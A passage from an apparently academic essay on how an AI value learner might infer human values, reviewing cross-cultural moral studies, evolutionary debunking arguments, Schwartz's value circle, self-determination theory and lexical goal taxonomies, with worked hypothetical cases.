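Even if everyone agreed that a rule is good, a learner would still not know how much the rule matters. Curry and colleagues could record only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. They had the impression that societies rank the rules differently. Some seemed to put family before the wider group and others the reverse, and some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. The researchers also found 18 passages that described a conflict between two of the rules, and half of these conflicts were between family and group.

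The philosopher David Wong, another commenter on the study, gave the example of Confucius, who said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi said that a son should do what is right when it conflicts with following his father. Both could agree that loyalty to parents and respect for property are good and still give opposite advice.

People can also agree on a rule but disagree about what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the study, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. A learner that observed only one of them would treat that player's judgement as a stable view of fairness, even though it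 depended on how much work the player had done.

In another experiment they cite, people were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged both acts equally wrong. People can therefore weigh the same considerations differently when deciding what they would do and when judging what is right, so an AI that aims to learn moral intuitions cannot infer them from behaviour alone.

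Now suppose Anna discovers that her brother has stolen from a neighbour. The cross-cultural studies give the learner good reason to put positive weights on both family and property, but no reason to make them equal. If its designer took "universal" to mean "equally important to everyone", the learner would treat Anna's decision to protect her brother, or to report him, as a lapse in her planner. The learner needs other evidence about the weights, such as surveys of how important people consider different values, or Anna's own choices in similar cases.

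### Whether an evolved value deserves trust

Dearnaley regards an evolutionary origin as a reason to count something as a human value, but many philosophers regard it as a reason for suspicion. Dale and Saad illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it, the belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. We may be in the same position with our values if natural selection gave them to us because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

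Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs this argument at moral realists, who think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to have led us to true moral beliefs. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street finds this unacceptable as science. She gives up realism and argues that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it.

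Dearnaley is not a realist either, so this argument does not refute his definition. More limited arguments still pose a problem for it. Dale and Saad list philosophers who use evolution to discredit only certain values, such as a desire for retribution or a preference for our own species. Even an AI that aims only to serve people's preferences has to consider these arguments, because people may want to give up a value when they learn where it came from.

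It would be hard for an AI to learn how to respond to debunking arguments. Inverse reinforcement learning would need many examples of people responding well to them, but experts disagree about what a good response is. An AI could also learn the wrong lesson. Dale and Saad imagine one that correctly rejects favouritism towards our own species because it grew out of tribalism, and then rejects the importance of friends and family on the same grounds.

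They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because a wrong change could make a safe AI dangerous, while a right one would not be enough to fix a dangerous AI. They also suggest giving decisions to a group of AIs with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument would lead to inaction more often than to disaster.

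Suppose Anna's assistant notices that she favours job applicants from her home town, and that she is paying for her brother's operation with money that could save several strangers. Evolutionary theory explains both as loyalty to her own people. If the assistant told her this, she might be ashamed of favouring the applicants and start hiding their addresses from herself, but still pay for the operation without hesitation. The assistant cannot infer this difference from the origins of the two loyalties, so it should point out the pattern and let her decide what to change.

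## Schwartz's circle of basic values

Ethnographers' records show which rules people approve of but give little evidence of how much each rule matters to them. Psychologists try to measure this with surveys. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, they most often use the theory of values that Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published in 1992. The theory defines a basic value as a broad goal that a person treats as a guiding principle across situations, and it lists ten.

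Unlike the evolutionary theories, Schwartz's theory deals with goals that people endorse and can talk about. It arranges values in a circle, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. If Schwartz is right, an AI that had learned two or three of Anna's values could make a good guess at the others.

### Ten values from three requirements

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives the basic values from three requirements of human life. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. People need to talk about their goals to pursue them together, and values are the terms they use. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third requirements, because conversations and groups don't last long if people act on every impulse. Self-direction comes from people's need for mastery and for independence in dealing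 with others.

This resembles Kenrick's reasoning about recurring problems, but Schwartz does not ask whether a goal helped our ancestors to reproduce. Curiosity and concern for strangers can therefore qualify. The derivation is loose, so someone else could derive eight values or fifteen from the same requirements. Schwartz also checked the list against earlier theories, questionnaires from different cultures, and religious and philosophical texts. Researchers in 18 countries then added values they thought were missing from the survey. These correlated with the existing values as expected, and none indicated an eleventh basic value.

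Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, later divided the circle more finely, into nineteen values.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, tolerance, nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often | Caring, dependability |
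| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Rules, interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal, societal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
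| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought, action |

The other two of the nineteen are new. Humility, which means recognising one's own insignificance, comes between benevolence and conformity. Face, which means protecting one's public image, comes between security and power.

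Schwartz's list covers several cases that the earlier lists could not. Anna's donations to the malaria charity fit universalism, and her wish to bury her grandfather with the rites of his church fits tradition.

### Neighbours and opposites

The rows of the table follow the order of the circle, so the last value is next to the first. Achievement is roughly opposite benevolence because someone who works hard for success has less time for friends who need help. Stimulation is opposite tradition because people who seek novelty find it hard to keep old customs. Achievement and power are neighbours because success tends to bring authority. The values blend into one another, so researchers can divide the circle into four, ten or nineteen parts, depending on how much detail they need.

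They can also cut it in half in two different ways:

| | Social focus | Personal focus |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Self-transcendence | Openness to change |
| Self-protection | Conservation | Self-enhancement |

The groups on the left concern a person's relations with others, while those on the right concern the person's own interests and abilities. The top row expresses a wish to grow and explore, and the bottom row expresses a wish to avoid anxiety and loss. Groups diagonally opposite in this table are also opposite on the circle.

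### From questionnaire answers to a circle

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate 57 abstract values, such as equality and loyalty, as guiding principles in their lives. This worked less well with teenagers and people with less education. A second questionnaire therefore gives short portraits of people, each a sentence or two about what is important to that person, and asks respondents how much each person is like them. One portrait, for example, describes a woman who thinks it is important to obey all the laws. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the newest version around the world. This version has three portraits for each of the nineteen values, and the answers run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire never uses the word "values", so it also suits people who have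 never put theirs into words.

Some people give high marks to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average answer from each of their answers to see what matters most to them. They call this centring. The table shows invented answers from four people, with the centred scores in brackets.

| | Stimulation | Achievement | Security | Benevolence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 (+1) | 5 (0) | 4 (−1) | 5 (0) | 5 |
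| Her brother | 1 (−1) | 2 (0) | 3 (+1) | 2 (0) | 2 |
| Her mother | 4 (0) | 3 (−1) | 4 (0) | 5 (+1) | 4 |
| Her manager | 3 (0) | 4 (+1) | 3 (0) | 2 (−1) | 3 |

Before centring, the correlation between stimulation and security is 0.83, mostly because Anna gives high marks and her brother gives low ones. After centring, it is −1. The correlation between achievement and benevolence changes from 0.45 to −1, and the other four pairs have a correlation of 0 after centring. To draw the circle, we put values with a correlation of −1 at opposite points and values with a correlation of 0 at right angles. The order around the circle is then stimulation, achievement, security and benevolence, as Schwartz predicts.

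If ten values were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the correlation between any two would be the cosine of the angle between them. Each value would have a correlation of 0.81 with its neighbours, 0.31 with the next values along, then −0.31, −0.81 and −1 with its opposite. Schwartz predicts only the order of the values, not that they are evenly spaced. Real correlations are less regular, so researchers use multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map and puts two values further apart the lower their correlation.

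Centring partly creates the conflicts between values, because a person's centred scores always add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores on others. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) reports that without centring, almost all the correlations were positive, even those between opposite values. The rank order of the correlations stayed similar, so the negative correlations depend on centring but the circular order does not. Someone may care more than most people about both security and excitement, and still put security first.

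Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, accept that a person's average rating is meaningful, not just a habit of ticking high or low numbers. They centre the answers anyway because they are interested in trade-offs between values. Trade-offs matter to a value learner too, but it should not treat a centred score below zero as a sign that the person dislikes the thing.

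### Tests in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz's first tests, in 1992, covered 20 countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the newest questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, which means people answered the three portraits for a value fairly consistently. Humility was the least reliable, meeting this standard in only four groups.

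When the researchers pooled the groups, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. They then compared each group's map with the pooled one. The social–personal direction matched well in all 49 groups. The growth–protection direction matched well in 40, but clearly did not match in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

Whether scores from different countries are comparable depends on measurement invariance, which has three levels. At the configural level, the same portraits belong together in every group. At the metric level, the same increase in how much people care about a value also raises their answers by the same amount in every group. At the scalar level, people who care equally about a value also give the same answers in every group. Two thermometers with equal-sized degrees but different zero points would reach the metric level but not the scalar one. If each were in a different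 room, they would show which room had warmed up more, but not which was warmer.

Self-transcendence, openness and conservation values reached the metric level across all 49 groups. Self-enhancement values came close after some adjustments, and no values reached the scalar level. Researchers can therefore compare how values relate to each other in different countries, but a learner should not conclude that Brazilians care more about security than Finns do because their average score is higher. The scalar level may be easier to reach with fewer countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in eight countries, an earlier version of the questionnaire reached it for ten of the nineteen values, and for all nineteen under a method that tolerates small differences.

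In about half of the groups, people did not clearly distinguish between the self-enhancement values of achievement, wealth and control over others. The statistical fit was worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where life is insecure.

This is strong evidence that people in many countries recognise these values, but the samples are not representative. Local researchers mostly recruited whoever was easy to reach, and the average age was below 25 in 19 of the 49 groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider age range. It tested 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that the questionnaire measured all nineteen values consistently.

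### A ranking that most countries share

People in different countries also tend to rank the values similarly. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries. On average, people rated benevolence highest, followed by self-direction and universalism, which tied. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition came next, and power came last. The average correlation between one country's ratings and those of the other countries was 0.92. Schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54 gave similar results.

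The main exceptions were the samples of black Africans, who put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the reason is large households, where rules matter more than independent thinking. The average household in the African countries had more than ten people, but they did not test this explanation.

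Schwartz and Bardi explain the ranking of values that most cultures share by what societies need from their members. Cooperation within families and other close groups matters most, so parents everywhere teach benevolence. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, which favours self-direction. People must also be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing. But the pursuit of power often harms others, so societies discourage it.

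The low rank of power does not show that people care little about status, though it seems to refute Watson's view that people live for power. In the newest questionnaire, the portraits for power describe people who want to be rich or tell others what to do. Wanting recognition for one's achievements counts as achievement, and protecting one's image counts as face. Both of these rank in the middle, which fits the middling score for status in the surveys of Kenrick's seven motives.

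The ranking could serve as a learner's prior, and it also shows which answers are informative. If Anna puts benevolence first and power last, the learner has found out almost nothing about her, because most people do the same. Schwartz and Bardi make a similar point about groups. American students also put benevolence first, but that doesn't show they are unusually caring. Compared with students elsewhere, they rated benevolence only slightly above average and universalism 1.7 standard deviations below average.

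### From populations to one person

The shared ranking also limits how much a learner can infer from a person's nationality. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, which they take as evidence against strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity showed the pattern they would expect if people within a culture shared a value and cultures differed on it. If a learner's only information about Anna is that she is Polish or Korean, it should therefore keep a broad prior for most of her values.

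Most tests of the circle compare people with each other, but a value learner has to model how one person's values fit together, and a pattern across a population need not hold for each member. Witte and colleagues work out how a person whose values fit the circle perfectly would rank them. Someone who puts stimulation first should put hedonism and self-direction next, followed by achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, with tradition, conformity and security at the bottom. They derive a ranking like this for each of the ten values and then check which one best matches a real person's answers.

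Rudnev and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that looked for the circle within individuals. In 2017, Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz examined samples from Britain, the United States and Iran and concluded that almost everyone's priorities followed the circle. In 2014, Tobias Gollan and Erich Witte found a good fit for more than 70% of respondents across Europe, with a poorer fit in the south and east. These results are encouraging, but the circle did not fit a sizeable minority of Europeans well in the second study. A learner should assume that the circle probably holds for any given person, and drop that assumption if evidence about that person contradicts it.

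### Where the circle flattens

The weaker fit in southern and eastern Europe is part of a larger pattern linked to countries' level of development. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002, but for less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia. This share tended to be higher in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.76. Strack and Dobewall conclude that the circle is an ellipse or even a line in less developed countries.

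A little algebra shows what happens to the four groups of values when the circle flattens. Let p be how far a person favours personal over social goals, and g how far the person favours growth over self-protection. If the two are independent, we can write the person's scores as:

- openness to change = p + g
- self-enhancement = p − g
- self-transcendence = −p + g
- conservation = −p − g

If p has a variance of 1 and g has a variance of v, the correlation between openness and self-enhancement is (1 − v)/(1 + v). On a perfect circle, v is 1 and the correlation is 0. If v falls to a quarter, this correlation rises to 0.6, and the correlation between openness and self-transcendence falls to −0.6. Openness and conservation remain perfect opposites whatever v is. Flattening the circle therefore changes how neighbouring groups relate but leaves the two diagonal conflicts unchanged.

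Rudnev and colleagues found much the same pattern, with weaker correlations, in 376 samples from 104 countries. Opposite groups correlated negatively in every sample. Openness and self-transcendence, which are neighbours on the circle, also correlated negatively almost everywhere, as did conservation and self-enhancement. Openness usually correlated positively with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence. So the social–personal opposition dominated in most countries, and the growth–protection opposition was pronounced only in richer ones. In richer countries, the correlations between neighbouring groups were closer to zero, and national income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between countries.

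The researchers suggest that people who struggle to meet basic needs have less opportunity to pursue growth. Two findings count against the alternative explanation that people in poorer countries understood the questionnaires less well. The pattern appeared with three different questionnaires, so a flaw in any one of them is an unlikely cause. Also, once the researchers allowed for income, countries with more schooling had flatter circles, the opposite of what we would expect if confused respondents had caused the pattern.

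Rudnev and colleagues also describe an earlier study that sorted Europeans by their value profiles. About 80% belonged to four groups that differed mainly in how much they favoured social over personal goals. The other 20% valued both openness and self-transcendence highly, and some poorer countries had no respondents in this group.

Income alone does not explain the pattern. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) combined 318 correlation tables, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them by pattern into eight clusters. Three clusters matched the theory well. Two clearly did not, and in those two the values split into a social and a personal side. One of these two consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, but other Eastern European samples were in a cluster that came closer to the circle. The questionnaire,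 the way the survey was run and the respondents' ages all seem to affect the result. Steinmetz and colleagues also warn that multidimensional scaling, which most of the favourable studies used, tends to make data look circular.

We know least about people with little schooling. Schwartz and Bardi concede that rating abstract values does not suit some of the world's population, and six of their samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, did not distinguish several of the ten values. The portraits are easier. *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues) used them with a representative sample of 3,210 South Africans and with 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, and found structures similar to the predicted one. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* (Döring, Schwartz and colleagues,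 2015) reports supportive results from a picture-based survey of children aged 7 to 11, but the children lived in Europe, the United States and New Zealand. None of these studies tested the theory on adults who hunt, herd or garden for a living, as many participants in the research on shame do.

### Ideals and motives

People may answer these questionnaires by describing who they would like to be. Schwartz partly wants to measure this, because values in his theory are standards people use to judge actions. When Schwartz and his colleagues revised the portraits, they removed references to desires and feelings and asked only about what is important to a person. The questionnaire can therefore measure Anna's values well and still miss many of her motives.

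Schwartz and Bardi's explanation for the shared ranking makes such a gap more likely. If parents and leaders everywhere teach that seeking power is bad, people will rate power low even if they want it. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people's ratings relate to what they do, including how they vote and which branch of medicine they choose. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who tend more to present themselves favourably do not rate values as more important.

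The second reply covers only differences between people. If nearly everyone underrated power by about the same amount, comparing more and less vain respondents would not reveal it. The first reply is more promising, but a value can predict some behaviour even when other motives drive most of it. How well values predict action is a question for separate research.

A learner would make a serious mistake if it used the survey scores as Anna's reward function. Suppose she puts benevolence first and power last, but spends most evenings working for a promotion that would put her in charge of her colleagues. The learner would have to treat those evenings as a failure of her planner. That might be right if she has drifted into a career she doesn't want. But she might also want the promotion and be reluctant to admit it, or need the money for her mother's care.

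### What a learner would infer from the circle

The circle is attractive because it reduces what a learner has to find out. Instead of estimating ten weights for Anna, the learner could estimate how far she leans towards social or personal goals and towards growth or self-protection, then infer the ten weights from those two estimates. The circle would also rule out many strange combinations of weights, which is the kind of restriction Skalse and Abate recommend.

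The list is too coarse in places, however. Benevolence covers both Anna's brother and her friends. If she chooses between helping a friend move house and looking after her brother's children, both options score about the same on benevolence, and the AI would learn little from her choice. The nineteen values separate caring from being dependable, but they still group family with friends.

The circle also makes the learner treat support for one value as evidence against its opposite. Suppose it has seen Anna keep her church's fasts and insist on a traditional burial, and estimates that she is one standard deviation above average on conservation. In the samples that Rudnev and colleagues analysed, the correlation between conservation and openness ranged from −0.86 to −0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that Anna is above average on openness is only 5% under the strongest correlation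 but 31% under the weakest. A learner that assumed the strongest correlation everywhere would be 95% sure that Anna is less open to novelty than average, and the assistant might never tell her about a cheap flight to Peru.

The error can be larger where the circle is nearly flat. Kwame, a hypothetical trader in Ghana, borrows money to buy a second shop and hire staff. The learner infers that he values power most. In Witte and colleagues' ideal rankings, someone who puts power first should put self-direction and universalism last, so the learner concludes that Kwame doesn't care about making his own decisions. It recommends that he join a chain that would pay him more but choose his stock, prices and opening hours. But in most of the countries that Rudnev and colleagues studied, and especially in poorer ones, people who care more about self-enhancement also tend to care more about openness.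 Kwame may well have bought the shop because he wanted to run it his own way.

A designer could estimate the correlations separately for each country, which would help with Kwame but less with Anna, who may be an exception. A safer design would give the circle a small influence on the prior and let the assistant test its guesses when a mistake would do little harm. The assistant can tell Anna about the flight in one message, and her answer is better evidence about her love of novelty than all her fasts are.

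## Psychological needs and lists of goals drawn from ordinary language

Anna's answer about the flight to Peru would show whether she wants to go, but not whether the trip would do her good. The theories so far mostly describe what people want or endorse. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, is about what people must have in order to do well. It lists three basic psychological needs:

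- Autonomy means acting willingly. Pressure frustrates it, whether the pressure comes from other people or from oneself.
- Competence means feeling able to achieve what one sets out to do. Failure and self-doubt frustrate it.
- Relatedness means having close and genuine connections with others. Exclusion and loneliness frustrate it.

### Needs and wants

Needs in this sense are like vitamins, which benefit even people who have never heard of them. If relatedness is a need, close relationships should benefit even people who do not value them. Other psychologists think that people learn what to value from their culture and benefit mainly from getting what they value. If they are right, a learner that infers what people want has most of the information it requires.

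Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) compared the two views in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*. They first asked nearly 700 students in Belgium and China, aged about 17 on average, how far each need was met and how important it was to them. Students whose needs for autonomy and competence were met had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression. These links did not differ significantly with how important students considered the need. Meeting the need for relatedness was not separately linked to either outcome, and the autonomy questions worked poorly in China.

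The researchers then wrote a better questionnaire, with 24 statements such as "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do", and gave it to 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. This time they also asked students how much they wanted changes in their lives that would satisfy each need. They used half the sample to choose the statements and the other half to test their predictions. The table shows the average difference in each outcome, in standard deviations, for a difference of one standard deviation in one need, holding the other two constant.

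| Need | Life satisfaction, when met | Vitality, when met | Depressive symptoms, when frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | Not significant | 0.42 | 0.17 |

These results are adjusted for family income and for how satisfied students were with their health and finances. They did not differ significantly between the four countries or, again, by how much students wanted a need met. Autonomy came closest to an exception, since it seemed to benefit students slightly more if they wanted more of it, but the coefficient for that difference was only 0.07, which is small compared with most of the links in the table.

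Some earlier experiments and surveys found that people with stronger motives benefit more. These studies often measured motives indirectly, for example from the stories people tell about pictures. Chen and colleagues reply that people with weak motives also benefited, only less, and that the motives were not quite the same as the needs. For instance, wanting to beat other people differs from wanting to feel capable.

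The larger weakness is that students answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone in a good mood may give cheerful answers about both needs and life satisfaction, and a statement like "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" is close to a symptom of depression. So the study is decent evidence that the needs matter about equally whether or not people want them met, but it cannot show that meeting a need makes anyone happier. Previous studies in several countries had also linked the three needs to well-being. But according to Chen and colleagues, few had checked whether their questions measured the same thing in each country, and none had directly compared the strength of the link across countries. They add that poorer and less educated people would provide a harder test than university students.

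### Whether autonomy is a Western ideal

Many cultural psychologists accept that everyone needs company but doubt that everyone needs autonomy. Middle-class Americans learn to make their own choices and express their own opinions, while people in much of East Asia learn to value harmony with others. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries.

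Self-determination theorists reply that this objection confuses autonomy with independence. A daughter who follows her parents' advice because she trusts them acts autonomously, while one whose parents push her out to fend for herself may be independent without being autonomous. Research on teenagers in Belgium, China and Greece found that who made a decision was a separate matter from how willingly the teenager went along with it.

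This reply is a little less convincing because of how the questionnaire was made. Chen and colleagues dropped the statement "I feel free to do things my own way" because it worked differently in China, where it seemed to suggest independence. A critic could say that autonomy looks universal only because they removed the parts that were not. But theorists had defined autonomy as willingness long before this study, so dropping a statement about independence was reasonable. The Chinese students also expressed the strongest desire for more autonomy, averaging 3.71 out of 5 against 2.45 in Belgium. The researchers established only metric invariance, so we shouldn't read much into the size of that gap, but it gives little reason to think the students in Beijing were indifferent to pressure.

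The narrower definition makes autonomy harder for an AI to observe. If Anna takes a job that her mother recommended, her choice is the same whether she trusts her mother's judgement or dreads an argument.

### Three attempts to let the data supply the list

Deci and Ryan's three needs, like most of the lists so far, come from theory. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* points out that psychologists still disagree about how many motives there are, and even whether motives are separable. Some researchers have therefore tried to find the structure of goals in ordinary people's answers. Three of the most ambitious attempts are *The Structure of Goal Contents Across 15 Cultures* (Grouzet, Kasser and colleagues, 2005), *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) and *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals* (Wilkowski,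 Fetterman and colleagues, 2019).

| | Grouzet and colleagues | Talevich and colleagues | Wilkowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 statements based on theory | 161 motives, mostly from psychologists' earlier lists | 1,060 English words related to goals |
| Participants | 1,854 students in 15 cultures | 489 people in the United States | 1,026 people in two samples |
| Task | Rate how important each goal is | Sort the motives into groups by similarity | Rate commitment to approaching or avoiding each goal |
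| Result | 11 goals around a circle with two dimensions | Three broad clusters, which divide into nine and eventually 44 | Four dimensions |
| Names | Intrinsic–extrinsic, self-transcendent–physical | Meaning, communion, agency | Prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention, tradition |

Grouzet and colleagues call a goal intrinsic if pursuing it tends to satisfy the three needs directly. Their examples are self-acceptance, close relationships, helping the community and good health. Extrinsic goals, such as wealth, popularity and an attractive image, depend on rewards or praise. The two groups were on opposite sides of the circle in all 15 cultures. On the other dimension, spirituality was opposite physical pleasure.

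Schwartz's circle places conformity near benevolence, but in this circle Grouzet and colleagues found it almost directly opposite close relationships. They think conformity as a personal goal is mostly about winning approval. So if Anna goes along with what her neighbours expect, a learner using Schwartz's circle would raise its estimate of how much she cares about her friends, and a learner using Grouzet's would lower it.

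The choice of goals limited the results the study could produce. Seven of the 11 goals came from earlier research on intrinsic and extrinsic goals, and Schwartz's work inspired three of the others. The researchers expected the two dimensions they found. They acknowledge that others might name the dimensions differently and that they left out goals such as knowledge and beauty.

Talevich and colleagues began with a much broader list, including many things people try to avoid. They counted how often participants put two motives in the same group. A computer joined the motives that were grouped together most often, then joined those clusters into larger ones. This produced a continuous tree, which three of the researchers discussed and decided where to divide into levels. The cluster for meaning contains morality, religion and self-actualization. Communion contains family, health, social life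 and avoidance, and agency contains competence and success at work.

Participants were instructed to set their own values aside, so the tree shows which motives people consider alike, not which they want. Power and morality are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle but only on different branches of the tree. Both results can be right, because goals such as running a company and helping refugees may compete for a person's time without being opposites in meaning. Similarity judgements can help a value learner decide which features to list separately, but they don't provide weights for those features or show which weights tend to go together.

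Wilkowski and colleagues came closest to taking their list from ordinary language, since they started from the English vocabulary. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together from person to person, and got four dimensions. Prominence covers goals such as fame and power, inclusiveness covers accepting all kinds of people, negativity prevention covers avoiding things like conflict, and tradition covers religion and other established customs. Further studies with 1,396 people supported the same four dimensions in a shorter questionnaire.

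### How the choice of words affects the result

The four dimensions look more like Schwartz's values than the evolved motives. Tradition is on both lists, inclusiveness resembles universalism, and prominence resembles power and achievement. Two of the evolved motives, finding a partner and caring for relatives, have no dimensions of their own. The 44 clusters in Talevich and colleagues' taxonomy are more mixed, with sexual intimacy and family life alongside curiosity, religion and social justice. Talevich and colleagues write that their taxonomy represents all the motives in Kenrick's revised pyramid, although the closest thing to hunger among its 161 motives is a wish to eat nutritious food.

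Part of the difference comes from how principal component analysis works. Suppose that k words all have a correlation of r with one another and none with any other word. Their component accounts for as much variation as 1 + (k − 1)r single words. Forty words for fame and success with correlations of 0.3 would therefore account for as much variation as 12.7 single words, while three words for curiosity with correlations of 0.6 would account for only as much as 2.2. Researchers keep the largest components, so a goal with many near-synonyms is more likely to become a dimension.

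One could defend this reliance on vocabulary by arguing that people invent more words for things that matter to them. That is plausible for differences between people, because people often discuss them. But a goal that everyone shared to the same degree would not produce a dimension, however many words there were for it, because the method relies on differences in people's answers. So the absence of a family dimension is not evidence that family matters little. Starting from the vocabulary of another language might also give different dimensions.

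The arrangement of goals changes again when undesirable ones are included. *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?* describes a follow-up in which 504 undergraduates and 257 online participants rated a large number of goals, including ones that most people want to avoid. The undesirable goals formed three groups: elitism, which appeared opposite inclusiveness; rebellion, opposite tradition; and disrepute, opposite prominence. In Schwartz's circle, the opposite of seeking power is concern for everyone's welfare, but here the opposite of seeking prominence is seeking a bad reputation. A learner that used this map would not take Anna's ambition as evidence that she cares less about strangers.

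Researchers can also limit which motives a study finds by choosing the categories in advance. Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating Motivation*, took seven motives from a literature review, including care, achievement, anger and fear, and asked people to assign words to them. This method can show whether people distinguish the seven motives, but it can't identify motives missing from the list.

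A designer could still use these lists to check for missing features. If a learner has no feature for one of the 44 clusters, such as appreciating beauty, the designer should have a reason for leaving it out.

### A learner that knows only wants

Suppose that after a breakup, Anna stays at home on 95 of the next 100 evenings when friends invite her out. At β = 1, the learner infers that going out is worth 3 units less to her than staying in, so the assistant starts declining invitations for her. The learner has predicted her choices correctly, but if relatedness is a need, the assistant may be making her lonelier. Chen and colleagues mention that people whose needs go unmet for a long time may stop valuing those needs. If that happened to Anna, her choices would become steadily less informative about what would help her.

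Asking Anna about her needs would help, but the learner would have to interpret her answer correctly. In the four-country study, students who felt more pressured wanted more autonomy (a correlation of 0.41), and those who already had autonomy wanted less (−0.34). But in the earlier study, students who had more autonomy rated it as more important (0.33). The desire for more of something may therefore fade once it is met, as hunger does after a meal. If the assistant helped Anna to see her friends and her desire for company then fell, a learner that treated desire as a fixed weight would infer that she no longer cared about them and stop helping.

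### A learner that assumes needs

A designer could include needs by having the assistant score each option as R + λN, where R is the reward it infers from Anna's choices, N is its estimate of how far the option meets her needs, and λ is the weight given to needs. If an evening out has an R of −3 and an N of 4, it scores −1 when λ is 0.5, so the assistant would decline the invitation, and 1 when λ is 1, so it would accept. Anna's past choices cannot determine λ, because λ describes how the assistant should treat her rather than what motivates her. The designer has to supply it as a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

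If λ is too high, the assistant will overrule Anna on weak evidence. The link between relatedness and vitality was only 0.22, so someone could easily be better off alone for a few months. Self-determination theory provides some protection, because an assistant that accepted invitations against Anna's wishes would frustrate her need for autonomy. It could instead pass the invitations on to her and, when she goes, ask her the next day how she felt afterward.

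That protection is incomplete because the theory also counts pressure from oneself as a threat to autonomy. If Anna keeps her church's fasts partly out of guilt, the assistant might urge her to give them up for the sake of her freedom, even though she endorses them.

The assistant could also be too quick to treat money as a shallow goal. Grouzet and colleagues found that the goals of financial success and close relationships were somewhat nearer each other in poorer cultures than in richer ones, and suggest that people in poorer cultures may seek money to look after their families. They had no samples from sub-Saharan Africa, but the same may be true of Kwame, who may have opened his second shop in Ghana to pay his children's school fees. An assistant that classified his goal as extrinsic might advise him to work less and spend more time with his children.

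## What people do compared with what they say they value

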